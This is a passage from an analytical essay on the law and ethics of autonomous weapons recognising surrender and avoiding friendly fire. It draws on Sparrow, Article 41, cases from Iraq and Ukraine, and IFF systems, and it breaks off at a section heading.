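States disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender. Belgian and French manuals list it as a sign of surrender, while the American and Canadian ones treat it mainly as a request to talk. The British manual gives a request to talk as the flag's only legal meaning, but notes that individual soldiers and small groups use it to surrender in practice. Buchan concludes that the law does not recognise the flag as a surrender, but the ICRC includes it in its definition, along with raised hands, discarded weapons and "any other suitable fashion". A weapon could avoid the dispute by holding fire whether the flag means surrender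 or a request to talk, though some enemies could exploit the pause.

The US law of war manual also requires that the other side be able to accept the surrender, a condition that Article 41 doesn't contain. In one of its examples, an anti-aircraft crew shoots at one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second attacks. The second aircraft can't land and take prisoners, so on the manual's view the crew is still a lawful target. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition, arguing that anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender is already hors de combat, whether or not anybody can take them into custody.

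Soldiers who surrender lose their protection from attack if they commit a hostile act. The commentary's examples include going back to fighting, trying to contact their own side and destroying equipment. In practice states also count a refusal to obey reasonable orders, such as to kneel or stand still. During the Falklands War, the head of the British Army's legal services said that troops who were still under fire could stay in position and tell surrendering Argentines to come forward. If the Argentines refused, and obeying would not have put them in the crossfire, they would remain lawful targets. Attackers therefore have to keep watching soldiers after they surrender. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving war crimes, quotes a commentary explaining that soldiers who have laid down their arms don't become prisoners of war until they are in enemy hands, and that without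 Article 41 nothing would protect them in between.

A surrendering soldier is trying to be noticed, but the wounded and unconscious may give no signal at all. The attacker has to infer their condition from posture, stillness and visible injuries, and an injury alone is not enough, since a man with a shattered leg can still fire a machine gun. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* reflects this difference. It lists signs of surrender without qualification as something software could recognise, but people who are hors de combat only "potentially".

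### Retreating, ceasing fire and hiding

A soldier who runs away has not surrendered. After the Gulf War, critics objected that American forces had kept attacking retreating Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border. The Department of Defense replied that a retreating force remains dangerous, citing the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, where a Marine division and its attached troops, outnumbered four to one, defeated two Chinese armies while withdrawing. Buchan found no treaty or manual that treats retreat as surrender.

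Soldiers who stop shooting haven't necessarily surrendered either. They may have run out of ammunition, or may be waiting for the attacker to come closer. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) considered a weapon that would attack only people who are firing, since they clearly haven't surrendered. He expected enemy troops to learn quickly to stop firing whenever the weapon was near. They would be entitled to do so, because troops who hold their fire to escape attention aren't claiming any protection. The weapon might be useful for stopping the enemy from firing, but it couldn't attack troops who held their fire while moving or waiting in position.

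Hiding is also lawful, but it doesn't protect soldiers from attack if the enemy finds them. Hinck and colleagues proposed a wider rule that would protect everyone who isn't actively fighting. That would include soldiers who are asleep, retreating or under a camouflage net, all of whom the enemy may lawfully attack. An army might accept that much restraint in a few places, but probably not as a general rule.

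An attacker doesn't normally have to offer opposing forces a chance to surrender, except when they have parachuted from an aircraft in distress. Article 42 forbids attacking these people during their descent. If they land in enemy territory, the enemy must give them a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. Article 42 doesn't protect airborne troops, and an observer can't tell whether someone under a parachute is one of them without knowing what happened to the aircraft.

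### Perception and context

Sparrow's article is about whether an army could ethically use autonomous weapons that do not reliably recognise surrender. He saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently sophisticated machine couldn't learn to recognise it, since people can. But he expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

Part of the difficulty is perception. Sparrow concedes that machines can tell a tank from a civilian lorry, and suggests they might find soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier who had just dropped his rifle at his feet would still match that description. To spare him, the machine must also recognise his actions, by detecting that he has let go of the weapon, left cover and put his hands up.

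In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not robustly recognise objects in real time from a moving machine across a range of environments. The drone footage tests described earlier show that this no longer holds as a general claim, though unfamiliar conditions still cause failures.

Sparrow's point about recognising actions has held up better, although research has advanced here too. *ATRACT* (2026), a paper on drones that help to triage casualties, cites several methods for recognising actions and estimating body posture from the air, the most recent published in 2026. The earlier results on steep camera angles and on questions about intent still fit Sparrow's prediction that objects would be easiest for machines to recognise, actions harder and intentions hardest. His estimate of several decades now looks too long for spotting raised hands in a clear view, though settling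 this would require a public test of a surrender detector.

The other part of the difficulty is context. The actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is really a matter of recognising intentions, and he distinguishes three:

1. The person intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control.
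2. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it.
3. He intends to make it negligent or unreasonable for the enemy to miss it.

A soldier who has decided to give up but stays silent in a cellar has only the first intention. If he calls out softly, hoping the patrol upstairs will hear him over the gunfire, he has the second as well. When he walks into the open in daylight with his hands up, he acts on all three, because nobody watching could shoot him and claim an honest mistake.

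Sparrow includes the third intention because surrender is a performative act, like making a promise. Under the right conditions, including a real intention to stop fighting, a person surrenders by signalling surrender, and is then no longer a lawful target. Because the signal changes a person's status so completely, it has to be more than a hint. The third intention also corresponds closely to Article 41, which protects a person once the enemy should have recognised his surrender.

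A machine does not necessarily have to read minds to recognise surrender. Article 41 requires a clear expression of intention, and the judges in the Korbely case looked for raised hands. A detector that reliably recognised a dropped rifle and two raised arms would catch many real surrenders without representing anyone's intentions, so Sparrow's argument from context is weaker for these standard gestures than he suggests. His argument is stronger in other cases, because the law doesn't limit surrender to a fixed list of gestures and the same movement can mean different things.

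In an exercise that Jasutis and colleagues give soldiers, forty enemy combatants put down their weapons and start walking towards a trench from 200 metres away. At 50 metres, twenty of them begin to run. They may be starting an attack, or escaping from fire by their own side. It matters whether anyone told them to approach slowly. If the context suggests a trick, the defenders may attack the runners, but they must consider separately whether the other twenty still mean to surrender. A model that classifies gestures is no help, because to tell an attack from an escape the defenders need to know what people said earlier and who else is shooting.

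### False surrenders

Perfidy makes genuine surrender harder to recognise. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol 1* defines it as leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way is illegal. The treaty's examples include feigning surrender, feigning wounds and posing as a civilian. Camouflage and decoys are legal because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

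A weapon that always spared people with raised hands would be easy to exploit. Sparrow describes soldiers who signal surrender whenever the weapon threatens them and resume fighting as soon as it moves away. If the weapon doesn't record or transmit what it sees, nobody may find out. Testing the detector beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, since the enemy would start faking surrenders only after learning that it worked. As more of the signals became false, the probability $p$ in the earlier detector calculation would fall, even if the software recognised raised hands as accurately as before.

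A weapon that discounted signs of surrender would kill people who had given up, as human soldiers have done. Jasutis and colleagues report that in 2003 Iraqis pretending to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not surrender correctly. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said his forces had killed many Tamil Tigers but taken few prisoners because the Tigers often hid suicide bombers among people surrendering, so soldiers shot Tigers on sight. He had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy, but false surrenders do give soldiers a reason to shoot, and most of the people harmed as a result had no part in the deception.

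Hinck and colleagues want to harden their model against deliberate manipulation of the image. That would help against a pattern painted on a jacket to confuse the software, but not against a false surrender, in which the soldier really has raised his hands and the model correctly detects the gesture.

Even after one false surrender, a machine can't safely assume that the next is false. Sparrow imagines a unit that signals surrender, fires on the weapon after it breaks off its attack, and then signals again. Before attacking again, the weapon would need to determine with high confidence that both signals were deliberate deceptions. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers were shot dead when they went forward to accept the surrender. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not.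 The shooting would have been perfidy if the men with the flag fired, but not if the shots came from others who had not seen it.

People can partly test whether a surrender is real by giving orders and seeing whether the other side obeys. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi troops told Islamic State fighters who had offered to surrender to come out in small groups. The fighters refused, and were in fact planning a mass suicide attack. A drone with a loudspeaker and enough fuel to wait could use similar tests. It could also be set to accept surrenders more readily than the Marines in Iraq did, because if the surrender is false and the fighters shoot at it, the army loses only a drone. Only machines designed to wait have this advantage. The army also has to accept that some of the fighters it spares may later kill its soldiers.

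### Tanks, warships and infantry in a city

In some kinds of warfare, the signals of surrender are distinctive enough that a machine has a good chance of recognising them. The table combines Sparrow's examples with signs from Buchan, Jasutis and colleagues, and a Case Matrix Network list of evidence.

| Setting | Signs of surrender |
|---|---|
| Tanks | The crew turns the turret to face backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank |
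| Submarines | The crew announces it by underwater telephone, or surfaces, flies a white flag and takes to the deck or boats |
| Warships | The crew stops firing, lowers the ship's flag, signals with flags or lights, or boards the lifeboats |
| Aircraft | No agreed standard; pilots may waggle the wings, jettison weapons, lower the landing gear or use the radio |
| Infantry | Soldiers put down their weapons and raise their hands; other signs vary |

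A reversed turret is large and rigid, and tank crews seldom have a reason other than surrender to turn the gun away and stand outside in view of the enemy. But crews also climb out of burning tanks, and they can fake a surrender as well as anyone else. Sparrow thinks the problem of recognising surrender hardly arises in air combat, because there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender. That makes the designer's task easier but does not help the pilot, whose clearest way of leaving the fight is to bail out.

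Infantry in a city are close to the hardest case for recognising surrender. Walls and smoke hide them, and they may appear for only a moment. They may belong to a militia with no uniform and no training in how to surrender. Civilians nearby may also raise their hands out of fear. A civilian who takes no part in hostilities can't surrender in the legal sense, since he was never a lawful target, but mistaking him for a surrendering soldier would be harmless because the weapon would still, rightly, not fire at him.

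Sparrow examines several policies, including giving troops electronic surrender beacons, and thinks the most promising is to confine autonomous weapons to settings where signals of surrender are clear. He cites the American CAPTOR mine, which fired a torpedo at enemy submarines only while they were submerged, so it was very unlikely to hit one that had surfaced to surrender. But such a policy excludes many of the uses armies want, including drones that search trenches for soldiers.

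He is less hopeful about weapons that attack only equipment, or that use supposedly non-lethal force. A shot at a ship's gun can pierce the hull, and a rubber bullet can kill if it strikes the temple. These weapons would kill fewer surrendering people, but people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with them either. Attacking only uncrewed vehicles would avoid the problem, provided the weapon could detect whether anyone was inside.

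### How reliable a machine should be

People also fail to recognise surrender, sometimes because they don't try. Sparrow sets out three standards that a machine might have to meet:

- **Human performance.** The machine does about as well as soldiers actually do in the field.
- **Reasonable expectation.** It does about as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered.
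- **Near perfection.** It almost never mistakes someone who has surrendered for someone who hasn't, or the reverse.

Suppose that 100 soldiers try to surrender during a campaign and the troops facing them kill ten. Six die because the troops fired without checking properly, and four because smoke or darkness would have hidden the surrender from even a careful soldier. A machine that would have killed eight of the 100 meets the standard of human performance. To meet the standard of reasonable expectation it could kill about four, and near perfection would require a number close to zero. (These figures are invented.)

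Sparrow argues that consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, should accept human performance as the standard for machines. Once a machine is better at recognising surrender than the soldiers it replaces, using it saves lives. A consequentialist would still have to count the machine's other effects, such as deaths caused by enemy fighters whom it wrongly spares.

People who think that we owe duties to each individual, whatever the totals, should insist on at least the standard of reasonable expectation. We don't owe a surrendering soldier any less because we sent a robot instead of a person. Under the standard of human performance, it also doesn't matter who dies. The machine's total could be better than the troops' even if all eight of its victims were wounded men who could raise only one arm and whom any attentive soldier would have spared.

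The argument for near perfection is that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all. Soldiers fall short partly because their senses and attention are limited, and there is no obvious ceiling on how well a machine could do. Sparrow finds this position arguable but more contentious, and he leaves the choice between the standards open. He says "near" perfection because no amount of testing can prove that a machine will never fail. Even with better software, a machine can't tell whether a man has his hands up if smoke blocks every sensor, so the only way to meet the standard then is not to attack.

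Sparrow wrote about ethics and left the law to others, but Article 41 is closest to his standard of reasonable expectation, because it prohibits attacking someone whom the attacker should have recognised as having surrendered. If an army adopted human performance, another of his three standards, it would be accepting an average that includes soldiers who broke the law.

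## Surrendering to a drone or a robot

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed machines since at least 1991. In the best-documented cases, a person watched through the machine's camera and decided how to respond. These cases are good evidence of what a remote operator can do, but only indirect evidence about weapons that act without one.

### Iraqi soldiers and American aircraft

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, American battleships bombarded Iraqi trenches on Faylaka, an island near Kuwait City. The ships flew Pioneers, small unarmed drones whose cameras showed the crews where the shells landed. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the USS Missouri had already devastated the island's defences when the USS Wisconsin sent its drone over. The crew flew it low so that the Iraqis would hear the engine and know that the ship was targeting them. The Iraqis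 waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew called the ship's captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

The accounts, all American, differ on the details. A U.S. Navy chronology credits the Missouri's drone, describes hundreds of soldiers waving white flags, and lists the event under 1 March, after the fighting had stopped. HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation* reports that forty soldiers surrendered to the Wisconsin's drone on 27 February because they thought it had a pilot on board. There may have been more than one surrender, since the Navy's fact sheet reports that every unit flying Pioneers saw people trying to signal to the drone at some point.

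On 3 March, Navy helicopters with loudspeakers rounded up 1,405 Iraqis on the island and flew them to a ship. Whichever date is right for the signal, at least two days passed before the roundup. The drone could do nothing with the men in the meantime, but its crew had seen the signal and could report it to someone with authority over the guns.

An American helicopter crew handled a surrender very differently in February 2007, according to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010. An Apache was pursuing two suspected insurgents in Iraq when they got into a lorry. The Apache fired on the lorry, and the men came out wanting to surrender. The log records a military lawyer's advice that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew attacked again and killed both.

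The obvious criticism of this advice is that Article 41 contains no exception for aircraft. A defender of the lawyer could cite the American manual's condition that the attacker must be able to accept the surrender. That defence would depend on whether the helicopter could keep the men in view until ground troops arrived, but the advice as logged ruled out surrender to any aircraft. The advice is also hard to reconcile with Faylaka, where the US Navy treated a signal to an unarmed drone as a real surrender.

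The Apache crew had recognised that the men were trying to surrender. The mistake was in the rule the lawyer applied, so even a perfect surrender detector wouldn't have saved them.

### Russian soldiers and Ukrainian machines

Ukraine has tried to make surrender to aerial drones routine. In December 2022 its General Staff released a video explaining the procedure to Russian soldiers. A soldier contacts a government hotline called "I Want to Live" and arranges to meet a drone. When it arrives, he raises his hands, then follows it to Ukrainian troops. The operator doesn't have to guess what the gesture means, because the soldier has explained his intentions in advance.

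Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, had made no such arrangement when Ukrainian drones attacked his trench near Bakhmut in May 2023. He gestured at a drone's camera, pleading for his life. The Ukrainians watching on a screen had decided to kill him, but they changed their minds after seeing his gesture. They used a drone to drop a note telling him to follow the drone. He did, and Ukrainian troops took him prisoner. The Wall Street Journal interviewed both Anitin and the Ukrainians involved, which makes this one of the better-supported accounts.

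Ukrainian forces later began capturing soldiers with ground robots. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) describes two Russians surrendering in the summer of 2025 with their hands in the air and following orders. No Ukrainian soldier was in sight. A pilot was controlling the ground robots and drones from miles away. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the Ukrainian unit, told CNN that it took the position without firing a shot. He also claimed that ground robots and drones had never before stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, which CNN considered hard to corroborate.

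Zinkevych wants many more robots at the front but is not sure that fully autonomous ones belong there. He thinks a human must always make the final decision, partly because he doubts that AI could reliably tell friend from enemy.

Another capture took place in the winter of 2026. Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam. Ukrainas aizstāvji publicē operācijas video* reports that three Russian soldiers came out of their shelter with their hands up after small attack drones had been striking them. The operators of a ground robot and an aerial drone monitored them on the way to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took them prisoner. One of the three was wounded. The account is based on a video posted on social media, and Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* credits the story to the website Dialog.UA.

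Zougla.gr's *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδόθηκαν σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ μάχης*, which relays reports from two British tabloids, identifies what appears to be the same robot as a Droid TW-7.62. This model has a remotely controlled machine gun and uses AI to find and track targets. Because a person still controls the gun, surrendering to this AI-equipped robot is not the same as surrendering to an autonomous weapon.

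Ukraine made the largest claim in the autumn of 2026, when it announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in a counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukrainian forces dropped heavily armed robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. But the Ukrainian army's video of the prisoners shows human soldiers guarding them, and it isn't clear that any of the 250 surrendered to a robot. Some of the men said they had run out of supplies, had been eating bark and grass, and did not want to die in vain. CNN could not verify the video or the number, although prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the command and supply failures behind the surrenders.

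Most of these accounts come from the side that took the prisoners, which has reason to publicise its successes. An army is unlikely to release footage of a man being killed after he raised his hands. The cases therefore show that people can surrender through a drone or robot, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

In the successful cases, the operators recognised raised hands, but they also held their fire, told the soldiers where to go, watched for signs of a trick and led them to people who could take them into custody. Some of these tasks could be automated, such as playing a recorded order to walk east. But the Bakhmut crew had to work out how to communicate with a frightened man who didn't know the procedure, which a fixed routine might not have managed.

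### Whether a machine can accept a surrender

A drone can't search a prisoner or lock him up, so some people argue that nobody can really surrender to one. Sparrow attributes a version of this view to the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, who holds that there must be a unit able to accept the surrender and take effective control of the troops.

When a soldier surrenders, he normally gives up fighting and the enemy gives up the right to kill him. If nobody can take him prisoner, he may gain protection while giving up very little. Troops who know this could surrender to every machine that finds them. Sparrow adds that if no crewed unit were near enough to collect them, they would be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Each side might then come to treat every surrender to a machine as perfidy, which he thinks would be disastrous.

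The wording of Article 41 suggests that a soldier's surrender can count before he is in custody. It lists being in the enemy's power and clearly expressing an intention to surrender as separate grounds for protection. There would be little need for the second ground if surrender counted only in custody. Sparrow agrees that an autonomous weapon must recognise surrender even if it can't take prisoners.

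Whether a surrender can work depends on the whole force, not just the machine. The Iraqis on Faylaka waited for helicopters, and the Russians walked to Ukrainian positions. Either may be harder where there are few soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in ‘We don’t have infantry’, reports that in some sectors at most twelve Ukrainian fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. A prisoner there may have to cross a long stretch of open ground under fire, possibly from his own side.

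A soldier's movements are easier to interpret if the operator has given him instructions. If the operator tells him to walk towards a certain wood and he runs the other way, that is some evidence that he is trying to escape. If he has been given no instructions and walks off after half an hour, he may be escaping, looking for someone to surrender to, or assuming that the weapon is no longer targeting him.

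Denying that anyone can surrender to a machine also creates a problem with the ban on denying quarter. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid declaring that no quarter will be given. Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with such an order, or fighting on that basis. Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to hunt soldiers across a valley for a day. If none of them can surrender to it, the army no longer has to worry that the weapon will miss a surrender, but the soldiers it finds have no way to give up.

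The army could reply that it never intended this and would use a weapon that recognised surrender if it had one. It could add that attackers don't normally have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender. Sparrow thinks the issue depends on whether the ban requires armies to protect the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

Artillery supports the narrower reading, because firing a shell does not amount to denying quarter, even though nobody can surrender to it once it is in flight. But an observer who sees white flags can stop the next salvo. Nobody is in a position to do that with a weapon that keeps choosing targets for a day without supervision, so the comparison with a single shell isn't very reassuring.

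### Four possible remedies

Sparrow considers four ways to use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender, and finds that each either leaves part of the problem unsolved or gives up much of the weapons' military value.

One remedy is for the weapon to find a target and wait for a person to approve the strike. It must do this before every strike, because if it waits only when it detects a possible surrender, no one will review the surrenders it misses. This remedy is closest to what worked in Ukraine, where people controlled the machines throughout.

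The objection to requiring a person to approve each target is military. The weapon can't attack when it has lost its link, or when the fighting moves too fast for a person to make good decisions. It is also, by definition, no longer autonomous. That is a weak objection if the aim is to protect people who surrender, but it does mean the remedy gives up what armies wanted from autonomy.

John Canning, an influential figure in early American debates about armed robots, proposed that the robots attack weapons instead of people. He imagined a machine that would destroy rifles with a diamond-tipped saw. Sparrow doubts that a robot could disarm soldiers this way without endangering them.

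He also considers weapons that attack only other uncrewed machines, but objects that armies would have little reason to build them. That objection has weakened since 2015. In the spring of 2026, President Zelensky claimed that Ukrainian drones and robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, according to Kottasová and colleagues. A weapon that attacked only uncrewed machines would have many targets against an enemy that used them on that scale.

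An uncrewed vehicle may be carrying people. Ukraine first used ground robots mostly to carry supplies and evacuate casualties, and Jauns.lv describes a video of an armed robot evacuating a Russian soldier. A weapon that attacked every vehicle without a driver could kill a wounded man or a prisoner lying on one.

Under a **surrender beacon** scheme, every unit would carry a transmitter that sends an internationally agreed signal, and autonomous weapons would not attack anyone transmitting it. Aircraft, ships and tanks could plausibly carry one, but it is harder to imagine every infantry soldier having one, and harder still every militia member.

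A beacon would fully solve the recognition problem only if it became the one valid way to surrender to an autonomous weapon. Otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags. But if a beacon were required, a soldier whose beacon was broken or lost could not surrender to the weapon at all. Sparrow thinks it is debatable whether this is acceptable, since no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

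A more modest rule would require weapons to hold fire when they detect a beacon, without treating its absence as evidence that someone is still fighting. This would help the soldiers who have one and leave the others no worse off. Weapons would still need to recognise surrender visually, and soldiers could abuse a beacon as easily as a white flag. Ukraine's hotline also lets a soldier communicate his intention without relying on a gesture, and he speaks to a person who can ask questions.

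Sparrow's preferred remedy is to confine autonomous weapons to settings such as submarine warfare. The surrenders in Ukraine involved soldiers on foot. This remedy would protect such soldiers only by keeping autonomous weapons away from them.

### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow argues that it may still be ethical for an army to use a weapon that can't recognise surrender if the weapon is on a "tight leash", meaning that it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that its user is already watching. The user can check for signs of surrender before launching the weapon.

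Sparrow compares this to firing a torpedo. An American Mk 48 torpedo might take as long as forty minutes to reach a target at maximum range, and the enemy crew could surrender in that time. If the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering, its destruction would be a tragedy but not a war crime. It would be better if someone could abort the torpedo's run, but he sees no ethical failing in the torpedo's inability to recognise surrender by itself.

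Forty minutes is longer than many drones can stay in the air, so the length of the flight is not the only thing that matters. The person who fires the torpedo has also picked out a particular ship and checked it.

A weapon on a "long leash" may search for hours, days or months and attack targets nobody had identified at launch. Sparrow's example is an uncrewed submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. The longer the weapon searches, the more likely it is to encounter someone who has surrendered. The risk doesn't grow in proportion to time, because the enemy eventually takes surrendered troops away. Still, the person who launched the weapon knows almost nothing about the people it will encounter.

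The difference can be put in rough numbers. If a weapon meets $n$ potential targets, a fraction $q$ of them have surrendered, and it fails to recognise a fraction $m$ of those surrenders, then the expected number of attacks on people who have surrendered is

$$n \times q \times m$$

In an invented example, a missile with no surrender detector is fired at one soldier, who has a one in a thousand chance of surrendering before it hits. The expected number of surrendered soldiers attacked is $1 \times 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$. In the same example, a loitering munition that can attack repeatedly meets fifty soldiers over several hours. If 2% of them have surrendered and its detector misses 30% of surrenders, the expected number is $50 \times 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The munition has much better software, but it is three hundred times as dangerous per launch to people who have surrendered, and six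 times as dangerous per soldier it meets.

One could argue that a long leash is acceptable if few enough surrendered soldiers are expected to die and the person who launches the weapon takes responsibility for the result. Sparrow sets out two objections. The first is the ban on denying quarter, and the second is that the duty to take reasonable precautions may be owed to each person under attack. Even if a calculation before launch shows that few surrendered soldiers will die, nobody has checked whether this particular soldier has surrendered.

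Landmines are an obvious comparison because they can explode long after someone lays them, whether or not the victim has surrendered. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but many anti-tank mines remain legal even though they can't recognise surrender either. Critics and supporters of autonomous weapons can therefore both cite mines in their favour. Sparrow admits he is still conflicted about the long leash. He can see how a low enough risk might justify it, but feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

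One difficulty is deciding who carries out the attack. If launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, as the ICRC's view of activation suggests, the person who launches it is implicated whenever it kills someone who has surrendered. If the weapon is more like an aircraft that launches its own attacks, that person is further removed from the killing, but then perhaps nobody is responsible for it.

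### The case that clear signals are enough

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, responds to the objection that autonomous weapons can't read the subtle cues that distinguish someone who is surrendering from someone who is fighting. His argument has four main premises:

1. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender. Making the intention clear is their responsibility, and attackers don't have to work out what is in their minds.
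2. Machines can reliably recognise the standard signals, such as putting down weapons and raising hands.
3. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew doesn't have to notice everything that an infantryman in the trench would.
4. Distinction binds the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves. A weapon's limits restrict where people may use it but don't make the whole category unlawful.

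The first premise is persuasive for the standard gestures, as the Korbely case suggests, but it helps less with false surrenders. Wood notes that these are perfidious but doesn't explain how a machine would tell them from real ones. He also includes speech among the accepted ways to surrender, but a drone with only a camera can't hear a man shouting that he gives up.

The second premise needs better evidence. Wood's example of a system already in use is a set of South Korean sentry guns that, by some accounts from 2015, can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it. Wood describes these abilities only as claims. Recognising surrender is also much easier for a fixed gun covering known ground than for a drone diving on a trench through smoke.

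The third premise comes from a war crimes judgment after the Second World War that gave rise to the Rendulic Rule. The rule is fair to a pilot who couldn't have known that a man on the ground was unconscious, but applied carelessly, it would reward an army for buying weapons that detect very little. Wood rejects that use of the rule. He says that a system's limits don't excuse breaking the law, and that commanders must consider those limits when deciding where to use it.

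The fourth premise is central to the article. Wood imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can bomb the building and kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and rifles less well. He expects the drone to kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians because it will mistake some mops and brooms for rifles. Since both weapons are directed at the command centre and the drone kills fewer civilians, he concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, other things being equal.

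This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons simply because they make mistakes. Wood lists Sparrow among the critics who confuse weapons with their uses, but Sparrow also thinks that the use matters, and he accepts imperfect weapons if they are tightly controlled and used in suitable domains, so the reply has little force against him.

The example works less well for surrender. Proportionality, as Wood quotes the rule, weighs harm to civilians against military advantage. It doesn't permit an attacker to kill some number of surrendering soldiers. The drone in his example recognises people by their uniforms, so it would shoot a uniformed soldier even if he raised his hands when it entered the room. A bomb would kill him too, but in a single explosion, before he could surrender. The drone moves from room to room, so people have time to surrender before it shoots them.

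Wood comes close to acknowledging this in a footnote. He writes that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. So autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless an army uses them in a way that avoids the problem, such as a single strike that can't go on to hit the wounded. By that standard, the drone in the command centre must be able to recognise surrender before anyone may send it in.

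## Telling friend from enemy

A soldier who wants to surrender knows that he is in danger and tries to get the attacker's attention, but the lost patrol at the tree line gives no signal because it doesn't know that a machine gun is pointing at it. If the crew fires, that is friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces by people who meant to attack the enemy. American military documents often call it fratricide.

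Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%, and people made nearly all of the decisions to shoot. The share was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of American shots went wrong. But it gives a baseline for friendly fire among trained, well-equipped soldiers in a short, successful war.

### Identity, location and distance

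Sometimes an attacker sees a friend and mistakes him for an enemy. The British *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that on 25 March 2003 a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another Challenger 2 outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. Iraq had no Challenger 2s, so recognising the model would have been enough to prevent the attack.

In other cases the attacker knows there is an enemy but is wrong about where the enemy is. An observer may swap two digits in a grid reference or mistake one ridge for another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) admits that the Ranger platoon he led in Afghanistan in 2009 fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

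An attacker can also hit the right target and still harm friends who are too close to it, as when a shell lands on an enemy trench and throws fragments into the friendly trench opposite.

A better way of identifying people would have helped the tank crews at Basra, but it does little to prevent a wrong grid reference or a blast that reaches too far. Those problems require checks on where a weapon is about to land and who is nearby.

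### Query and reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and treats a correct reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. An interrogator on a ship, another aircraft or a missile battery transmits the query, and a transponder on the queried aircraft replies automatically.

In outline, the encrypted kind works like a password that changes every time. Both sides load the same secret key $k$ before the mission. The interrogator sends a fresh challenge $c$, the transponder computes a reply

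$$r = f(k, c)$$

and the interrogator checks the reply against its own calculation. An enemy who records one reply can't use it later, because the next challenge will be different. Coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003 used both an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

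A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, since an enemy would need to capture a working transponder and its key to fake one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The transponder may be broken or loaded with yesterday's codes, or an ally may use incompatible equipment. A crew may have switched its transponder off because the signal can give away its position. The fault may also be in the interrogator, in which case every friend in the area will seem not to reply. Civilian airliners, such as the one USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, can't answer an encrypted military query at all.

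Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) sorts things into friends and unknowns. A weapon treats unknowns as enemies only if someone has written a rule that makes it do so.

### Appearance, behaviour and shared maps

Appearance and behaviour, such as a tank's outline or an aircraft's speed and height, can indicate an enemy without the other side's cooperation. But friends can look and move like enemies, especially to a sensor that measures only a few things. Air forces try to make friendly behaviour distinctive by giving returning aircraft fixed routes, heights and speeds. This works only if the people on the ground know the arrangement and the planners know where those people are.

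With shared maps, each unit instead reports its own position automatically, and everyone sees the positions as symbols on a screen. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army was speeding up work on one such system, Blue Force Tracking, after the invasion of Iraq.

The positions on a shared map can be out of date. A soldier walking at 5 km/h covers 83 metres in a minute and more than 800 in ten, and a vehicle at 40 km/h covers about 670 metres in a minute. An empty area on the map means only that nobody has reported from there, so, like a missing IFF reply, it doesn't rule out friendly troops. The gun crew's map showed no friendly troops within two kilometres, although six were walking out of the trees.

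### Soldiers on foot

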